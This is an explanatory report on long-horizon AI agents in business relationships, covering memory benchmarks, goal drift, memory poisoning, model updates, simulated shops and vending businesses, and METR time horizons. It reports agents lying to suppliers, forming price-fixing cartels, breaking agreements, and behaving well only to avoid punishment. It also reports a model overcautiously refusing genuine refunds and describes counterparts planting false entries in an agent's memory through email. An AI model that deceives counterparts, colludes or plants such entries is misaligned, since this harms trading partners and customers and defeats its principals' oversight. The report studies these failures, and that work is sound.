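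The best result was 70.7%, by GPT-5.6-Luna with a memory system from Mem0. Claude Sonnet 5 scored between 26% and 36% with different software around it. Mem0 also built the test, and the researchers kept only tasks that GPT-5.6-Luna could do when given the relevant messages. This selection favours GPT-5.6-Luna, but it also means that most of that model's failures probably came from not finding or using those messages.

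*DyadMem* measures the same loss for more models. Its 61,210 questions cover facts about users and lessons about how a particular agent should work with a particular user. Models answered once with the right memories supplied and once from their own notes.

| Model | Right memories supplied | Own notes |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 95.0% | 74.9% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 96.3% | 70.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2% | 42.4% |

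GPT-5.6-Sol recorded only 13% of the items that human reviewers thought worth keeping, yet answered 70% of the questions. Many of the missing items evidently were not needed to answer the questions, or other notes covered them. Gemini 3.1 Pro recorded the most, 24%, but did worst of the three because it so often declined to answer.

Mistakes compound when each task builds on earlier ones. In *MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an agent might have to buy six products in separate sessions, with each product compatible with those already bought. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 79% of the purchases right but only 12% of the complete sets. Across all kinds of task, average success was between 9% and 20%, and no agent completed a single group travel plan. Adding a memory system often did no better than giving the agent its full history. *MemoryLake on MemoryArena* (2026) later compared memory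 systems on the same tasks but could not reconstruct some of the original figures. It also found no successful travel plans, and its best system completed only one set of purchases in 150 attempts. The agents in both studies are well behind today's best.

Searching raw records thoroughly may work better than relying on notes. *LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) contains 451 questions about the peculiarities of several websites, to be answered from records of up to 115 million tokens. The best ordinary search system answered 48.5% correctly, while an agent that treated the records as files and searched them with programs answered 72.5% correctly. Such searches can take minutes, which is too slow for a chat but acceptable when preparing for a yearly price negotiation.

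The strongest recent models may also have closed much of the gap. In *Openhagen Worlds* (2026), a set of simulated scientific investigations, a mid-size model succeeded in only 27 of 252 episodes at the highest level of the long-memory tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 71 of 84 of the hardest tasks of all kinds, compared with 32 for the mid-size model and 79 for a reference solver. These tasks have clear rules and no one to negotiate with, so the result is encouraging for the pump maker but is little evidence of how well models remember asides in emails.

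### Losing the thread

An agent can also do worse in a long conversation even when everything still fits into the context window. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) compared giving a model a complete instruction at once with revealing it piece by piece. Over more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models, performance was 39% lower on average when the instruction came in pieces. The models' best attempts were only slightly worse. Most of the loss came from a wider gap between their best and worst attempts, because a model that went wrong early rarely recovered.

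Later studies offer different explanations for the loss. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute it to misunderstandings between user and model rather than a lack of ability. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that models recovered part of the loss when the researchers removed the models' own earlier replies. The two explanations are compatible, because a model's wrong guess about what the user wants stays in the conversation and influences later answers. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) still found losses when models could search for information, and the highest-scoring models were not always the steadiest.

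In a negotiation, the other side nearly always reveals its needs piece by piece. If the pump maker's agent guesses in its first message that the foundry mainly wants volume, it may keep offering volume even after the foundry says it needs faster payment. Before each major offer, the company could have a fresh copy of the model read a clean list of what both sides have said. The result with removed replies makes this worth trying, though that study used mathematics problems.

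Agents may also drift from their goals over longer periods. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) measured how far agents departed from their assigned goal, relative to a neutral baseline, when they met competing goals or had first pursued another goal as a means to an end. All the agents drifted more over long tasks and under adversarial pressure, but some drifted much more than others. The researchers found evidence that, as the context window filled, agents increasingly matched patterns in what they had already seen. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), which builds on this work, also concludes that pressure from the context can undermine an agent's goals.

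This is a particular danger when a new purchasing manager takes over, because the agent's records contain three years of decisions that put price first, and it may keep deciding that way. The company could restate the current aims at the start of every task and mark which manager's instructions each old decision followed.

### False entries planted by a counterpart

A dishonest counterpart can plant false information in an agent's memory. *MemoryDojo* (2026) describes how false text can arrive in one session through a tool such as email, be saved when the agent writes its usual notes, and influence later sessions. The attacker doesn't need direct access to the memory. *MemPoison* (2026) considers harder cases, such as several entries that each look plausible and arrive over a long period.

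Suppose the foundry's agent mentions in a few emails that the pump maker pays for rush deliveries "as usual". No single mention seems worth disputing, but by January the pump maker's notes may list this as an agreed term. The foundry's agent might believe the claim too, since its own notes can also be wrong. A five-year relationship offers many more chances to add false entries than a single sale, and more time for them to take effect.

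*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that the design choices that help agents with long tasks, such as saving and retrieving information readily, also expose them to false entries. Existing defences against hidden commands only partly address the problem. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) also describes research on defences as limited. The source labels that Zhan and colleagues tested look promising because they don't require the agent to detect a lie. A claim about rush deliveries would stay labelled as the foundry's claim until somebody at the pump maker confirmed it.

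Some models already decline to act on memories that lack independent support. In one small test, Mishra and Mishra found that Claude Opus 4.8 correctly recalled revised refund amounts but sometimes declined to pay them, citing the lack of any evidence beyond its own earlier confirmation of what the customer had said. With all earlier sessions in view, it completed 75% of these tasks, while Claude Sonnet 5 completed all of them. Such caution would protect a company from invented terms but could also block genuine ones. If the foundry's agent behaved like Opus 4.8, it might refuse in the fourth year to honour the concession on the minimum volume because no manager had ever approved it. The pump maker's agent should have asked for written approval in the first year.

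### When a new model reads the old notes

The pump maker expects to change models about once a year, and even a better model can get some cases wrong that its predecessor got right. Researchers call these negative flips. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) counted them in a task where models judge whether a document answers a search query. With one prompt, the change from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash lost 2.3% of the earlier correct judgements, and the change from Llama 3 to 3.1 lost 6.7%. A different prompt produced far more losses in nearly all model families.

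Suppose the pump maker's agent handles 1,000 routine cases a month and gets 950 right. Losing 2.3% of those would create about 22 new errors. If the new model also fixed 30 of the 50 old ones, it would be better overall, but the foundry would see mistakes in matters that had always gone smoothly, and which ones would be hard to guess in advance. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for warning signs in models' responses and found none that worked everywhere.

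Habits can also change abruptly from one model version to the next. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4, 4.1 and 4.5 all left out the tests when they wrote programs in Rust, while Opus 4.6 kept every one. In Python, Claude Haiku 3 kept all the tests, Haiku 3.5 removed them all and Haiku 4.5 kept them again. A supplier may come to rely on habits that nobody wrote down, such as an agent's practice of confirming each order twice.

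The new model also has to work from its predecessor's notes. Salle and colleagues had the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 write summaries for other models. Claude Opus 4.6 did about as well with these as with its own, but GPT-5.4's score on reproducing research papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43. The test covered only three papers, and it doesn't show whether GPT-5.4 did worse because a weaker model wrote the summaries, because another developer's model wrote them, or both. But in *FlexA-Mem*, Gemini 3.1 Pro worked well from notes by GPT-5.4 mini.

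Before each change of model, the pump maker could give the new model the existing records and a set of past cases with known answers. One case should be the request to move half the orders to a second supplier, which would test whether the model finds the email about pallet sizes before it answers.

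## Simulated years of business with suppliers and rivals

An agent that finds an old email also has to use it to place better orders. Researchers can test this by having an agent run a simulated business for a year, during which it bargains with suppliers and can run out of money. These simulations are shorter than the pump maker's five-year agreement with the foundry, but the agent's earlier decisions still affect its later ones, so a bad purchase in January can cost it money in May.

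### A year of running online shops

The team that develops the Qwen models at the Chinese company Alibaba published the most detailed of these simulations, *E-Commerce Bench*, in August 2026. An agent starts with 100,000 yuan and runs up to four online shops for 365 simulated days. It looks for suppliers, negotiates prices by message, sets retail prices, ships orders and handles returns. Its score is the money it has at the end of the year. The products and suppliers are based on data from Alibaba's shopping platforms. The team ran 18 models five times each.

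The agent has to plan around delays. Most actions take part of a ten-hour working day, and a message to suppliers takes half an hour. The agent pays for goods immediately, but it can spend the revenue only nine days after shipping them, and only if it has withdrawn the money. The run ends if the bank account is overdrawn ten mornings in a row.

Whenever the conversation reaches 120,000 tokens, the software deletes about half of it, oldest messages first, and leaves no summary. The agent is told about this in advance and can save up to 20 notes outside the context window.

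For each supplier, a program decides every price, counter-offer and acceptance by fixed rules, and a language model puts the decision into words. Each honest supplier has a hidden lowest price for every product. The program reacts to the agent's price offers and ignores its arguments, so an eloquent agent can't talk the supplier below that price.

Of the 576 suppliers, 152 are fraudulent. Some cheat during the negotiation by selling a worthless membership, promising a discount that never comes or inventing a deadline, and they hold out for a higher price than an honest supplier would. Others bargain honestly but, after the agent has paid, deliver only 60% to 70% of the order or deliver defective goods, at least 40% of which customers return.

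### Profit, bargaining and fraud

The table shows eight of the 18 models, with averages over five runs. A bargaining score of 1 means the agent bought at the honest supplier's lowest price, and 0 means it paid the normal retail price. An agent that always accepted the first quote would score about 0.5.

| Model | Money at the end (¥) | Bankrupt runs | Bargaining score | Share of spending that went to fraudulent suppliers |
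|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,431,000 | 0 of 5 | 0.67 | 18.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 805,000 | 0 of 5 | 0.77 | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 702,000 | 2 of 5 | 0.70 | 16.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 498,000 | 0 of 5 | 0.66 | 5.4% |
| Qwen3.8-Max-Preview | 416,000 | 0 of 5 | 0.71 | 6.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 259,000 | 0 of 5 | 0.81 | 0.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 190,000 | 0 of 5 | 0.78 | 2.1% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 1,100 | 4 of 5 | 0.63 | 20.1% |

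GPT-5.6 Sol earned by far the most, yet it ranked 16th of 18 at avoiding fraud. About ¥689,000 a run, nearly a fifth of its spending, went to fraudulent suppliers. Much of that money still bought goods, because a short delivery contains most of the order and an inflated price stays within the range that honest suppliers quote. Sol also placed 282 orders a run, and the profit on the good ones outweighed the losses. Claude Opus 4.7 bargained best and lost almost nothing to fraud, but it closed only 74 deals a run. A company that looked only at profit would choose Sol and might never notice the fraud.

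The models contacted fraudulent suppliers about equally often but differed in how often they bought from them. Opus 4.7 ordered from 4.0% of the fraudulent suppliers it had contacted, and Sol from 31.7%. Agents also went back to suppliers that had cheated them. Of 1,141 agreements with fraudulent suppliers, 943 were for a product on which the agent had dealt with the same supplier more than once.

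In one run, GPT-5.5 ordered 150 packs of ibuprofen and received 103. The delivery notice gave only the number that had arrived, and the agent never compared it with the order. It placed 17 orders that year with suppliers that short-shipped orders. It also bought 12 smartphones and later checked how many had been returned. Four had sold and none had come back, so it ordered 20 more at a higher price. But customers take three to seven days to return a phone, and ten days later half of those sold were coming back. The pump maker could make the same mistake with housings that pass inspection and crack months later. Its agent would need to know how long a defect takes to show before it took a clean record as evidence that the housings were sound.

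The fraud rankings are rough because, for 15 of the 18 models, the share of spending lost to fraudulent suppliers varied so much between runs that its standard deviation exceeded its average. The researchers also disclose a flaw in the simulation. Suppliers' email addresses end in a number, and within each product category the honest suppliers have the lower numbers. No model seems to have noticed the pattern, since all of them contacted fraudulent suppliers about as often as they would have by choosing at random.

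Averages also hide the risk of bankruptcy. Two of GPT-5.5's five runs went bankrupt on day 17, before any revenue arrived, while the other three ended with about ¥1.18 million on average. An investor who could spread money over many such agents might accept that risk, but a foundry that depends on one customer would probably prefer an agent that earned half as much and never went bankrupt.

### Learning from repeat orders

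An agent that buys the same product from the same honest supplier several times can learn the lowest price that supplier will accept. To test whether agents used this knowledge, the researchers measured how far the price of each of 8,647 repeat orders exceeded the lowest price the agent had already paid that supplier for that product. They compared the average with what it would have been if the same prices had come in random order.

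Suppose an agent pays ¥105, then ¥110, then ¥120 for three orders. The second order costs ¥5 more than the lowest price the agent has paid so far, and the third costs ¥15 more, an average of ¥10. Over all six possible sequences of these prices, the average is ¥5.83. The agent's ratio is the first average divided by the second, or about 1.7. If the agent had paid the same prices in reverse order, the ratio would be 0, because no order would have cost more than an earlier one. A ratio below 1 means that prices tended to fall as the agent gained experience.

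Sixteen of the 18 models had ratios above 1, and for 15 of them the difference was too large to be chance. Only Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max-Preview did significantly better than random, with a ratio of 0.83. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.92, which could be chance.

One of Sol's negotiations shows how an agent can remember a good price and still fail to get it again. Ridge Express, a supplier, sold a medicine whose lowest price was ¥101.27. Sol had paid ¥103.11 for its previous order and now offered ¥102. The supplier asked for ¥131.44. Sol cited its old price and offered that, then raised its offer to ¥110 and settled at ¥116.74.

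Sol might have done better by repeating the old price. Under the simulation's rules, a supplier never walks away from an offer at or above the lowest price it will take, and it might accept any such offer. For one common type of honest supplier, the published formulas imply that repeating an offer just above that price up to three times has roughly a four in five chance of getting a deal. But the agent doesn't know the rules, and a refusal looks like evidence that the price has gone up. Most agents also bargained briefly, and two-thirds of concluded negotiations took only three turns, including the final acceptance.

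Alibaba's own model did best on this measure, so the choice of measure deserves some scrutiny. The researchers explain that the ratio clearly separated 53 of the 153 pairs of models, while comparing the first and second halves of the year separated only 15. In the half-year comparison, Opus 4.7 came first and Qwen3.8-Max-Preview second, although neither improved by more than chance could explain.

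The ratio also doesn't account for how much money is at stake. Claude Fable 5 had the second-worst ratio, 1.57, but its prices varied so little that it overpaid by only about 4% of the bargaining range on each repeat order, compared with about 7% for Qwen3.8-Max-Preview. Fable 5 also had the better bargaining score, so a buyer would have got lower prices by using it, even though it apparently learned less.

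Still, the wider pattern is discouraging. In the second half of the year, 16 models captured less of the bargaining range than in the first half, and 17 made a larger share of their deals with fraudulent suppliers. The researchers offer three possible reasons, whose effects can't be separated in this experiment: the software had deleted old prices from the conversation, agents made little use of their notes, and the models do not change during a run. Notes accounted for only 2.1% of all actions, and about a third of catalogue and supplier searches repeated an earlier search word for word. Agents may also have bargained less carefully as their businesses grew.

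### Loyalty without a reward

Suppliers in this simulation don't reward loyalty. Every repeat order starts a new negotiation with the same hidden lowest price and, on average, the same opening quote. The program that sets the price doesn't take past deals into account, but the language model that writes a supplier's messages can see them, so Ridge Express could tell Sol that it valued their "ongoing partnership".

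An agent that keeps buying from a good supplier even loses it sooner, because each supplier goes out of business after 10 to 20 orders, a limit the agent can't see. Suppliers closed this way 192 times in the 90 runs. The suppliers that promise a reward for loyalty are frauds. They offer the next order at 20% to 40% of the normal retail price and never keep the promise.

The simulated suppliers also don't penalize agents for ignoring them. A real foundry that held furnace time for an order and then heard nothing might be less willing to hold it again. Agents left 10.9% of negotiations open and never returned to them. The bargaining scores exclude these negotiations, and the records don't show whether an agent decided against the deal or forgot it.

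The simulation therefore tests whether an agent can learn about a partner, but not whether it can build a relationship, because nothing the agent does changes how a supplier will treat it later. The poor results still matter for the pump maker. A supplier whose lowest price never changes is about the easiest kind to learn about, yet most models failed to keep the prices they had negotiated. The foundry's costs change with the price of scrap iron, so the lowest price its agent would accept would be harder to track.

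The researchers have published their code, so others could add what is missing. For instance, suppliers might reserve scarce stock for customers that have ordered steadily, or quote higher prices to those that have abandoned a negotiation. An agent would then have a reason to accept a slightly worse price in spring so that it could get goods in autumn.

### Suppliers that believe what they read

In an older series of simulations, agents run vending machines and buy stock from suppliers played by language models. The first, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), gave each agent $500, charged it $2 a day and let it order stock by email. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and goods, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But every model broke down in some runs. In one, Sonnet wrongly assumed a delivery had arrived, failed to stock the machine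 and decided to close the business. When the daily fee continued, it tried to contact the FBI. The breakdowns were not clearly linked to when the context window filled up, so forgetting alone did not explain them.

The researchers' company, Andon Labs, has since built Vending-Bench 2. According to Epoch AI, the new version lasts a full simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers and late deliveries. Agents again start with $500, and their score is the average final bank balance across five runs. Futurism reports just over $8,000 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the Japanese site TechFeed reports $11,182 for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, the top score at the time. No recent result resembles the collapse over the $2 fee, though weaker runs still go wrong in more ordinary ways.

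An agent can get lower prices by lying to a supplier that reads and believes its messages. According to Claude World, a website about Anthropic's models, Opus 4.6 told one supplier in the older series that it bought more than 500 units a month "exclusively from you" and got a 40% price cut. It had actually been buying from competitors too, and it placed only one more order with that supplier. In the newer *E-Commerce Bench*, only offers move prices, so neither a false claim of loyalty nor actual loyalty would be rewarded. Over five years, the foundry could check such a claim by counting the pump maker's orders.

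Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 largely stopped deceiving others but did much worse than earlier Opus models. It sent fraudulent wholesalers about thirty times as much money as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run, and it accepted prices about twice as high.

Its notes were also disorganized. It rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run and kept a dozen overlapping files, with names such as "endgame_plan" and "ENDGAME_PLAN". It did better when Andon Labs lowered its reasoning setting. At the highest setting it wrote about five times as much reasoning, so the context window filled sooner and the software had to compress the conversation more than twice as many times. Andon Labs suspects that the extra reasoning made the model forget what it had already learned.

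Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 also earned less than Opus 4.7 at every reasoning setting. It went back to some of the older models' tactics. It falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price, and planned to turn a rival into a dependent customer whose prices it could dictate.

The models ranked similarly on some skills in the two simulations, but differently on profit. Opus 4.7 bargained better and lost far less to fraud than Opus 4.8 in both. It also made more profit than Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with a vending machine, but in Alibaba's simulation Opus 4.8 made about 2.5 times as much profit as Opus 4.7, and Fable 5 about 4.4 times as much. A single machine has little room for growth, so buying cheaply matters a lot. With four shops, an agent can make up for paying mediocre prices by selling more. The pump maker would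 learn more from an agent's bargaining and fraud results than from its final balance, because those results seem to carry over better from one business to another.

### Agreements between rivals

In a version called Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and compete for customers. They can email each other, trade goods and send money, and each tries to maximise its own bank balance. Unlike in Alibaba's simulation, the agents have partners who can respond to how they behave.

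On July 24, 2026, Andon Labs had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 compete. The agents knew that the others were AI systems, but each used a human name, so they couldn't tell which model ran which vending machine. TechFeed gives final balances of about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. Some press reports confuse these results with those from the test in which each agent works alone. Vending Times (2026) and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* both present Opus 5's $11,182 from the solo test as a result of the competition, which would make it the winner when it actually came second.

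Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol two and Kimi K3 one, according to Vending Times. These counts are hard to interpret without the number of agreements each model made. An agent that broke 11 of 100 agreements would be a more dependable partner than one that broke two of two. The counts also don't distinguish trivial breaches from ruinous ones.

One of Sol's breaches, described in a TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) quotes, involved the price of drinks. All three agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that none of them sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

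To see why this was tempting, suppose the three machines sell a total of 300 bottles a day and every customer buys from the cheapest. At $2.15, each agent sells 100 bottles and earns $65 a day. At $2.14, Sol sells all 300 and earns $192 a day until the others respond. If they start a price war the next day that leaves nobody any profit, cheating is more profitable than keeping the agreement only if the discount factor is below 1 − 65/192, or about 0.66. With one round a day and most of a year to go, the factor should be much higher, so Sol should have kept the agreement if it expected lasting retaliation. It finished first anyway, which suggests that the others' response did it little lasting damage.

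In five earlier runs with Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 started price-fixing agreements. Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to join them, but GPT-5.5 never did. Andon Labs then ran other business simulations, in which Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally likely to collude, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. Fable 5 also had more opportunities to collude, because it sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did. But the share of emails in which it tried to coordinate was also more than twice as high.

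Collusion was not necessary for success, as GPT-5.5 finished ahead of both Claude models in those five runs. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) relays a similar result from an earlier round, where GPT-5.5 won with clean tactics while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. That account comes from Sam Altman, who heads GPT-5.5's maker, OpenAI, but Andon Labs' posts also describe deception by Opus 4.7.

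### When keeping an agreement harms customers

Sol betrayed its partners when it cut its price to $2.14, but customers benefited slightly. In the example with 300 bottles a day, they saved $3 in total on the first day. If the others had responded by cutting their prices to $1.60, customers would have saved $165 a day compared with the agreed price. A score that counts every broken agreement as a failure of cooperation would count the end of a cartel as a failure, even though customers benefit from it.

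The pump maker wants its agent to detect breaches, make credible threats and leave a way back to cooperation, and the same skills keep a cartel together. In one run, Opus 4.8 agreed with two rivals to raise the prices of its main drinks by about 34%, checked that both complied and noted that the arrangement had held. In another exchange, it noticed a rival's price cut, warned that the rival would run out of money first in a price war, and offered to keep its own prices steady if the rival restored the old ones. Green and Porter's model of temporary suspensions, which fits the foundry's late deliveries well, was also originally about cartels.

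The pump maker could easily be the customer in such a story. Once its new manager has brought in a second supplier, the two foundries' agents might agree on a minimum price for housings. The pump maker would want its foundry's agent to refuse that agreement or break it, but still keep the promise about scarce castings. An agent that kept every promise would be a worse partner than one that could tell these two commitments apart.

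A better measure would record whether the agent kept each agreement when it could have gained by breaking it, and whether the agreement was legitimate. Legitimacy depends largely on how the agreement affects people who never agreed to it. Keeping a promise to deliver goods that a rival has already paid for would count towards an agent's reliability. Making a promise to fix prices would count against its judgement, even if the agent later broke it. This measure would give GPT-5.5 some credit for its refusals. A plain count of broken promises gives the same perfect score to an agent that refuses every cartel and one that joins them all and keeps its promises to them.

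Measuring reliability this way would require more legitimate agreements than the Arena seems to produce. The agents can trade stock and lend each other money, but much of the reported coordination concerned prices. Researchers could make useful deals more attractive, for example by letting one agent buy drinks cheaply and another buy snacks cheaply, so that both would gain from trading regularly for a year.

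### Whether simulated conduct predicts real conduct

The agents' only goal in these simulations is to end the year with as much money as possible. An agent may treat the simulation as a game in which deception is allowed, much as poker players bluff but do not usually lie to their friends. Some of the models' written reasoning supports this. Fable 5 wrote that it could skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". Before joining a cartel, Opus 4.8 considered whether the rules allowed messages about prices and whether anyone would report it.

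But the instruction to maximise profit can't be the whole explanation, because models given the same instruction behaved differently. GPT-5.5 turned down every cartel in the five Arena runs. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to collude because it put ethics above short-term gains. When Opus 4.8 declined, it was usually to avoid being punished. That difference would matter to the pump maker, since an agent that behaves well only when it might be caught would probably behave worse when nobody is checking.

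Fable 5's reasoning is harder to dismiss as play. In one run it ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", and later considered proposing a price-fixing deal that it could pass off as "market stabilization". But when Andon Labs tried to get it to commit insurance fraud, it refused, which it would have had no reason to do if it had regarded the exercise as a game. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids what is easy to detect rather than what does the most harm, but cautions against reading too much into one evaluation.

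The same model can also behave differently in other tests. TechFeed reports that in late July 2026 Anthropic described Opus 5 as having the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among recent models. The Arena results appeared within days. Both could be accurate, because a model may be honest with its users and ruthless towards rivals in a competition. The second kind of conduct matters more to the foundry, because it would be dealing with an agent that works for somebody else.

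A real company would also rarely give an agent such a bare instruction. The pump maker's agent would have spending limits, a legal department and a manager who reads some of its emails. But a real agent might wrongly conclude that it was in a test and behave as it does in one. Better evidence has to come from real transactions, which is why Anthropic has had a model run a small shop in its office.

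Simulations could still answer part of the question. Andon Labs could repeat the Arena runs with one added instruction to obey competition law and tell suppliers the truth. If the cartels and false quotes disappeared, a company could prevent most of this conduct by giving its agent better instructions. If they continued, the pump maker would need to check its agent's messages to the foundry, however carefully it had worded the instructions.

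## How long a task current systems can complete

In the simulated businesses, agents worked for a year, but most of their decisions would take a person a few minutes. METR's time horizons concern longer single tasks, and a company considering giving an agent a five-year contract will probably come across them.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR first measures how long each task takes people. It hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to finish as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person took an hour and another took four, the length would be two hours. For the 29% of tasks without usable times, METR uses an expert's estimate instead, according to *On the estimation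 and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026).

Each agent then attempts every task about six to eight times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Reviewers look for attempts in which the agent tricked the scoring program. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results. If *h* is the 50% time horizon and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, the predicted chance of completing a task of length *t* is

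1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β).

When *t* equals *h*, the predicted probability of success is 1/2 for any β. The 80% time horizon, the task length at which this probability is 80%, is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β).

In early 2026, METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and an 80% horizon of a little over one hour. A β of about 0.6 fits both figures, and the resulting curve predicts that the model completes 93% of ten-minute tasks, 82% of one-hour tasks and 33% of 40-hour tasks. These task lengths measure difficulty, not how long the agent can keep running.

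### The latest measurements

Progress in 2026 surprised even people who measure it. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, describes predicting in January that the best 50% horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 held the record then, at about five hours. A few weeks later Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours, and Cotra raised the forecast to more than 100 hours.

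The 12-hour figure was already very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks that METR thought would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. With so few unsolved tasks, the suite cannot easily distinguish a very good model from an even better one. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

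METR ran into the same limit in its June 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos 5. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved, and 38 of METR's hardest software tasks were not enough to establish an upper bound on its abilities. But Mythos 5 sometimes misread nuanced instructions. On an open-ended research task, it judged poorly which measures of success to pursue and which information mattered most. METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably run research projects lasting several weeks.

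On 20 November 2026, METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that some capabilities continue to improve exponentially and gives a doubling time of four months for the original chart.

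The models did worse on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely reason is that developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. This works well when a program can check an answer at once, as in coding and mathematics, and less well when success is hard to define or takes a long time to see.

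The pump maker's agent does both kinds of work. It can find out within days whether it ordered the right number of housings. But when it waived a penalty in the second year in return for a promise about scarce castings, nobody could tell whether that was a good bargain until castings ran short a year later. Nobody would ever have found out if there had been no shortage. The fast progress on coding tasks is therefore weak evidence about the agent's judgement in such bargains. METR similarly limited its claim in its November 2026 summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, calling the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks".

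### Why the estimates are uncertain

The older suite, on which METR based the 12-hour figure, has about 230 tasks. None is longer than 30 hours, and only 31 take eight hours or more, according to METR's January 2026 update. METR's analysis of its own method concludes that the choice of tasks is the largest source of uncertainty and can often halve or double a horizon. When METR left out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. A handful of machine-learning tasks accounted for almost all of the drop. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

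The estimated horizon also depends on the curve fitted to the results, and failing easy tasks can raise it. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, which it had not actually done, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. A few failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve slope more gently, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. Other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

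The human times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length. The longest tasks in the suite are probably among those whose length METR overestimated, which would inflate the best models' horizons. One attempted correction lowers those horizons by about 30%, but METR cannot rule out a reduction of anywhere from 0 to 60%. Most of these alternative estimates fall within the wide published confidence intervals.

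METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without this assumption and found that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes. Moving from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that no measure of AI capability has equal steps the way a thermometer does.

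This mostly affects the estimates for older models. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, and their curves nearly match the standard ones for the strongest models. Their more important warning here is that the existing data cannot show whether difficulty rises more slowly with human time beyond 30 hours or much faster.

Outside software, the time a task takes a person may be a poor guide to how hard it is for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier studies that found only a weak link between human time and AI success, both in understanding videos and across a broad range of paid work. The same could easily be true of long relationships. A buyer who was there in the second year needs a minute to remember the foundry's promise, while a newly installed model may have to search thousands of emails for it.

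METR's tasks also leave out much of what makes such work hard. METR rates each task on 16 features that make real work messy. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the average task has 3.2 of these features and none has more than eight. The tasks have a clear scope, need little outside context and are scored automatically. Deciding whether to believe the furnace story has no clear scope, depends on years of context and may never be scored.

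### How agents do on real work

Some companies have begun reporting how well agents do their staff's work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Results varied greatly by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, adds that they failed 75% of complex tasks in inference coding (writing the software that runs a finished model).

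These success rates are lower than METR's curve would suggest. With the figures for Opus 4.6, the curve predicts 70% success on three-hour tasks, while OpenAI's newer agents succeeded 46% of the time on tasks of about that length. The figures come from different models and different kinds of task, so the gap only roughly indicates how much harder real work is.

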